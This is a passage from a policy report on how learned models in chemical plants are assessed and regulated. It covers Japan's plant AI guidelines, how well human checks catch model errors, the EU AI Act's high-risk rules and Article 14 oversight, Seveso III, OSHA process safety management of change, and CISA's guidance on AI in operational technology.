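Covering factors in pairs means that any two conditions from different factors appear together at least once in the data. Four factors with three possible values each give 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen cases are enough to include every pair. However, those nine may not include a failure that occurs only when winter, a start-up and an unusual feed coincide.

Under the guidelines, developers either meet each requirement or explain why it does not apply. They must test every model before it goes into use, including models that will keep learning afterwards. Staff then check the running model at set times. The guidelines warn that even removing neighbouring equipment can affect a model, because it may change the sunlight or wind on the unit.

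No outside body has to examine any of this. NITE (2022), a government institute that assesses new safety technology, proposed that applicants whose AI has no field data yet assess themselves using the guidelines' record sheet, and that the institute use the result as evidence. The sheet is useful because it requires a company to write down its reasoning, but the people who fill it in may also have built the model.

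### Does a person in the loop reduce the risk?

The table gives a lower grade when a person checks the model's output before it affects the plant. This is reasonable, because an engineer may know about something the model does not account for, such as a recent repair. But a person reduces the risk only by catching errors, and the guidelines do not require anyone to measure how often this happens. If the model overlooks 2 thin pipes in every 100, the grade is the same whether the engineer catches 90 per cent of those errors, which reduces the rate to 0.2 in 100, or 30 per cent, which reduces it only to 1.4.

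The pipe-thickness model shows why the catch rate could be low. Suppose a pipe wall was 6.5 mm thick when last measured six months ago, and it usually loses 0.1 mm a month. The engineer expects 5.9 mm and the model estimates the same, but corrosion has sped up and the wall is down to 4.8 mm. Because the estimate matches expectations, the engineer has no reason to doubt it and misses the error.

Some of the published cases also count it as a benefit that less experienced people can do the work. Chiyoda and Seibu Oil write that their warning model lets inexperienced operators take "accurate and early actions", and JGC expects the same benefit for young maintenance engineers. These people get the same credit in the table as a veteran, although the inexperienced volunteers in Turin gave poorer answers about the plant when they had AI advice.

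The difference between the second and third columns is also small. A screen that shows "4.9 mm" supplements the engineer's judgment, but if it also shows the label "measure this pipe", the model is making a decision for the engineer to confirm. In the second row of the table, adding that label changes the requirement from grade 0.2 to a full SIL assessment. This makes some sense, because an engineer who sees only a number has to think about what it means. But the engineer may simply compare the number with a threshold, and a vendor has an obvious reason to leave the label off.

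Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC give the best example of a human check that could work. Their model sorts photographs of the places where pipes rest on beams into A (act), B (follow up) and C (no problem). Engineers look at the A and B images, and inspectors continue their normal patrols. Suppose the model wrongly puts 10 corroded places in C. If inspectors find 60 per cent of corroded places without seeing the model's results, they will find six of those 10 and miss four. If they stop looking closely at places marked C, they will miss all 10.

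The two companies list both the double check by patrol and less field inspection as benefits, but a plant that takes the full labour saving loses the double check. The Liaison Council recognises this problem in its own version of the use, where nobody sees the images that the model clears, and applies the strictest column.

The council also expects the human role to shrink. Its presentation *プラント保安分野ＡＩ信頼性評価ガイドライン及び活用事例集について* shows a progression from people who inspect and decide, to drones and sensors that collect data for people, to AI that decides and responds. For the time being, the council expects AI mainly to support human judgment.

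A company could justify the lower grades more easily by inserting errors into the model's outputs and recording how many its own engineers catch. The guidelines already ask for a check on quality in use, with a review by field staff, so the company could add the result to its existing records.

### International standards and newer guidelines

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, instead sorts models by their role in the safety system. The AI may be part of a safety function, used only to develop one, outside the safety function but able to affect it, or separated well enough to have no effect. A controller like the one at Yokkaichi would probably count as able to affect the safety function, since a bad control move could trigger the shutdown system. The report also sorts AI technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it, can cover it with extra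 methods, or cannot yet cover it.

ISO/IEC and the Japanese council both favour putting conventional software around the model to keep its behaviour within safe limits. ISO/IEC also discuss using several models together as a possible safeguard, but the Japanese council does not credit this.

AIST, whose work the plant guidelines follow, contributed to the ISO/IEC report. The report sets no requirements, so a company cannot certify a model against it. ISO/IEC are drafting a technical specification, TS 22440, that is meant to provide such requirements. The council promised to update its SIL 2 ban in line with international discussion when it next revises the guidelines, but the text still reflects the position in 2021.

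The plant guidelines are still based on the first edition of AIST's general guideline, which is now in its fourth. In *原子力分野の AI品質に係る基本的な考え方の開発*, Kawai, Onodera and colleagues describe a draft for nuclear plants that starts from the petrochemical guidelines and reworks their simple risk grading.

On 30 March 2026 AIST published the first edition of *マルチモーダル AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026), voluntary guidelines on quality management for AI that handles several kinds of data, such as text and images. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a government funding agency, commissioned the work. Washinmura's *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026) reports that in May NEDO and AIST, with two companies and the University of the Ryukyus, announced the guidelines as part of a set that also includes a practical guide to generative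 AI and methods for testing safety in healthcare and daily life. None of these replaces the plant guidelines.

A slide by AIST's Yutaka Oiwa in *マルチモーダルAIのセーフティと共通基盤* (2026) describes a change in AI development that affects plants. Under the 2020 guideline, developers built the data to match the specification and then trained the model on it. With generative AI, developers start from a large general model that matches no particular specification and add guardrails that match the specification.

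The plant guidelines apply the same data requirements to models already trained by others. An engineer can check that the records of one distillation column include every season and every grade of feed, but nobody at the plant can do that for a language model whose developer does not disclose its training data. Guardrails, which resemble the external safety mechanism in the 2021 guidelines, could partly make up for this. They should work well for a recommended valve setting, because an engineer can write down the highest and lowest safe values, but they would not help with a hazard that a language model leaves out of a HAZOP draft.

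## Legal duties in the European Union and the United States

Japan's guidelines for plants are voluntary, but plants in the European Union and the United States are subject to binding law. The EU's AI Act regulates certain AI systems, placing most duties on the companies that supply them. Plant safety law, which both the EU and the US have had for decades, places duties on the company that runs the plant, whatever tools it uses. Most of the models in chemical plants fall outside the strictest part of the AI Act, so plant safety law covers far more of them.

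### When a plant's AI system is high-risk

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and keeps its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Two categories matter to process plants:

- **Regulated products.** The AI system is a safety component of a product under one of the EU's product safety laws, or is such a product itself, and the law requires a third party to assess the product. The laws include those on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres.
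- **Infrastructure.** The AI system is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in road traffic or critical digital infrastructure.

The EU AI Act's list of critical infrastructure does not include chemical manufacturing, so a chemical company's model is high-risk mainly when it is part of a regulated product such as a pressure vessel.

Both categories depend on the term "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined the term in July. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The supplier determines the intended purpose. Software used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation, user assistance or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

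The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The software is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion, even though saving energy is not a safety function.

A controller like the one at Yokkaichi, which saves steam on a column containing butadiene, would raise the same question in Europe. Its supplier could argue that independent interlocks would turn a bad valve move into a safe shutdown. However, the Commission describes endangerment as an increase in hazard. In the distillation column example from the first section, the control loop failed once in ten years and the accident frequency was 10⁻⁶ a year. If a learned controller failed once in two years and nothing else changed, the frequency would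 be 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The hazard would be five times greater even though the interlocks worked as before. The Commission's description sets no threshold for the increase.

It is also unclear when a controller is part of a pressure vessel. The draft guidelines allow an add-on, a software update or a remote service to qualify. But a control vendor may install a model years after the maker sold the vessel, and the model may run a whole unit from the distributed control system. A lawyer could reasonably argue that such a model is a component of the plant, and that the plant is not a regulated product.

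The Digital Omnibus removed machinery, such as compressors, from the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A plant that uses learned controllers on both a compressor and a pressure vessel could have to follow two sets of rules.

### Why most advice falls outside

In *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the law firm McCann FitzGerald explains that the draft guidelines limit the high-risk infrastructure category to systems that directly protect the infrastructure, and only at companies that a member state has designated as critical entities. The same software at a company without the designation is not high-risk under this category.

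The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of high-risk and other AI systems. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water system is high-risk. A model that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is not, because existing safety systems work independently of it. A model that warns electricity grid controllers of a coming outage is not high-risk either, because it only adds to their options and a false warning causes no outage.

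That reasoning covers false warnings but not missed ones. As in the Borouge example, an operator who trusts a model that has given no warning may dismiss a real alarm. The Commission also classes as high-risk a model that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, but not a similar model whose findings a human operator checks. A supplier would struggle to tell which description fits its product.

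For regulated products, the draft guidelines list detecting abnormal behaviour and detecting wear that could lead to harm as possible safety functions. A model that estimates pipe thickness could therefore be a safety component of pressure equipment. The model in the Commission's gas pipeline example does a similar job but is not high-risk.

Language models that draft HAZOP tables and models that predict toxicity are normally not components of a product or of infrastructure, so they fall outside both categories. COMPAS, Evonik's advisory system at Marl and Antwerp, probably does too, since it recommends efficient operating points and an operator decides whether to use them. Companies that use such tools must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although the July amendment makes clear that they need not guarantee any particular level.

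### Human oversight under Article 14

For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the human oversight requirement. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The supplier either builds them in or identifies them for the user to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

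- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Automation bias is most relevant to advisory systems, but the classification rules exclude many of them. The provision on automation bias will therefore protect fewer operators than its wording suggests.

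A stop button is also of little use unless something or someone can take over. At Yokkaichi, halting "in a safe state" would require either a conventional controller that can keep the column stable or an operator who has stayed in practice at running it.

A supplier could formally meet the requirement on automation bias by adding a warning to the manual and a slide to the training course, but operators could still accept wrong advice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses the problem of checking compliance. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch, although a simulator test with deliberately wrong advice could measure the share they do catch.

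### The new dates

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for regulated products because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that buys a controller for a pressure vessel in early 2028 could run it for years without these duties. The exemption gives the company a reason to avoid improving the model. It is unclear whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change.

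### What Seveso III already requires

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, covers chemical plants and other sites that hold dangerous substances above set quantities. It is named after the Italian town where a chemical release in 1976 led to the first such law. The directive contains no rules on AI, but its duties are broad enough to apply to a learned model.

The company must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and be able to prove this to the authority at any time. Sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances must produce a safety report showing that the company has identified possible accidents and that its equipment is safe and reliable enough. The company must review the report at least every five years, and also whenever new technical knowledge about safety justifies it. The authority can request such a review. An authority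 worried about a learned controller could therefore demand evidence now, without waiting for 2028.

Before making a modification that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards, a company must review its safety report and tell the authority what it has updated. The company itself judges whether the consequences could be significant, so a company that regards its new controller as a minor energy project might not notify anyone.

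The European Union also requires a safety management system that covers hazard identification, training, alarm management, management of change and the reporting of near misses. Alarm management would cover a warning model that floods operators with false alerts. Near-miss reporting focuses particularly on failures of protective measures. A sensible company would also record each time an operator catches a dangerous recommendation from a model, so that it can judge how well its human checks work.

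Inspectors normally visit the largest sites at least once a year and smaller ones every three years, and the authorities must prohibit the use of a plant whose safety measures are seriously deficient. This power is stronger than any the AI Act currently gives them over a plant's models. Its usefulness depends on whether inspectors know enough to assess a learned controller.

### The US process safety management rule

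The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. The rule applies to processes with listed chemicals above threshold quantities, or with 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more of flammable gas or liquid in one place, with some exceptions. It has no provision specific to AI.

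The company must have a team with expertise in engineering and process operations carry out a process hazard analysis, for which HAZOP is one accepted method. At least one member must be an employee who knows the process being analyzed, and one must know the analysis method. The analysis must cover earlier incidents, human factors and the consequences if controls fail.

A language model may draft the table but cannot replace the team. However, the rule does not specify how the team must work, so six qualified people who approve a model's 200 rows in an afternoon might formally comply. An inspector could ask for the drafts and the team's changes.

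A team with the same expertise must update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years. The US Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Process hazard analysis*, accepts the same revalidation. Regular review is useful but can still miss hazards. The three Texas City HAZOPs, done five years apart, all missed the overflow.

### A model under management of change

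Before a company changes its process chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, it must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, the time needed and who must authorise it. Affected workers need training before the changed process starts.

These questions apply well to a learned controller. The technical basis would be the simulator, the tests and the record of the advisory trial. The answer on safety would cover what happens when a sensor freezes. The new procedures would set out when operators should stop the model and how they should run the unit without it.

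The exception is a "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as one that "satisfies the design specification". An engineer can check a new valve against its data sheet, but a learned model has no line-by-line specification, so the company writes its own. If that specification requires only that the controller hold the level within 5 per cent of its target, any retrained model that passes this test could qualify and skip the review. If it also covers the training data and the tested behaviour in upsets, nearly every retraining would need a review. The new model at Yokkaichi, which aims for 2 per cent, would need one under either specification because it changes the target.

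| Event | Does management of change apply? | Where the doubt lies |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting a model to the valves | Yes | Whether the company must also do a pre-startup safety review |
| Adding a screen with warnings or advice | Probably | Whether procedures have changed if operators follow the advice but nobody rewrites the instructions |
| Retraining on new plant data | Depends on the specification | Whether the new model is a replacement in kind |
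| Vendor updates a model it hosts | Same as retraining | Whether the plant hears of the update in time |
| Model learns continuously | Yes, on a strict reading | How to review each change before it happens |
| Model loses accuracy as equipment ages | No, because nobody has changed the model | Whether routine testing would catch it |
| HAZOP team switches to another language model | No, because the plant stays the same | Whether the team still does the analysis itself |

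A modification requires the pre-startup review only if it is significant enough to change the written process safety information, such as the safe operating limits or the list of interlocks. A learned controller that uses the existing valves and stays within the existing limits might change none of this information. It would then be exempt, even though the behaviour of this kind of model is the hardest to predict.

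The rule also requires companies to inspect and test their controls, including monitoring devices, sensors and alarms, and to document the results. If a warning model counts as a monitoring device, the company must test it regularly, and these tests could reveal a gradual loss of accuracy that management of change misses.

A company that retrains ten models every month would face 120 reviews a year, so it has a strong incentive to call each retrained model a replacement in kind. OSHA could settle the question with a short interpretation that treats a retrained model as a replacement in kind only if it passes the same fixed tests as the original, including simulated upsets and faulty sensors. Until then, a company can adopt this rule in its own procedures.

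### The cyber agencies' guidance

On 3 December 2025, US and allied agencies published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, voluntary guidance on AI in the computer systems that control physical equipment (US National Security Agency [NSA], 2025). The guidance came mainly from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also took part, and BP was among the companies that contributed.

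The guidance places responsibility for functional safety on people and advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Under the guidance, companies should first check whether an established tool would do the job. They should limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Where a model does change the control logic, companies should set points at which a person must step in, using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors.

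CISA and its partners want each AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, with a set level of poor performance that triggers the switch. They warn that operators may lose the skills needed for manual control. The training they suggest includes checking AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration readings or the operators' own senses. They also advise comparing a model's false alarms with how often real faults occur. TotalEnergies and Honeywell have not published this comparison for Port Arthur.

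CISA and its partners suggest routing recommendations from more passive systems through the plant's change management process. That works for advice to service a generator, but it could not work for a model that makes a hundred valve recommendations a day. The plant has to review that model and its limits instead of each recommendation.

Under the guidance, contracts should also require vendors to disclose where AI is embedded in their products, report signs that it can give improper advice, and let the operator disable it under agreed conditions. These terms are valuable, but a small refinery may lack the bargaining power to get them.

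### Regulating the AI system or the plant

The strongest reason to regulate the AI system is that the supplier knows things the plant operator cannot find out, such as what the training data contained and where the model failed in testing. Under the AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must provide documentation, so the buyer does not have to negotiate for it. Component suppliers must also agree in writing to share the information that the system's supplier needs. The European Union also argues that AI brings particular risks, such as unpredictable behaviour, which the AI Act addresses in addition to the product laws.

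The weakness of this approach is that the danger depends mostly on where the model is used. The same level controller may be harmless on a water tank and dangerous on a column full of butadiene. Classification also depends partly on how the supplier describes the product, which gives suppliers a reason to advertise efficiency and say little about safety.

A duty on the plant covers every tool, including a spreadsheet, a hosted language model or a controller built in-house. It already applies, and it requires the company to consider the model together with the plant's alarms, interlocks and operators. But the company largely judges its own evidence, and neither Seveso III nor the US rule specifies what evidence is enough for a learned model. The US rule was already in force when the tower at Texas City overflowed, and managers there had certified outdated procedures every year.

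European plants will eventually have both kinds of duty, at least for the few models that count as high-risk. The US would probably benefit most from adding evidence requirements for learned models to management of change, perhaps with stricter requirements where the potential harm is greater, as in Japan. These requirements would cover advisory models and in-house controllers, most of which would be left out if the US copied the AI Act's categories.

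Nobody has yet enforced the AI Act's high-risk duties because none applies before December 2027. The dispute so far is about scope. The law firm William Fry observes in *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* that the Commission has resisted pressure to read "high-risk" broadly. The Digital Omnibus then narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery out. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026). In the US, there appears to be no published case of OSHA citing a company over a learned model under the process safety rule.
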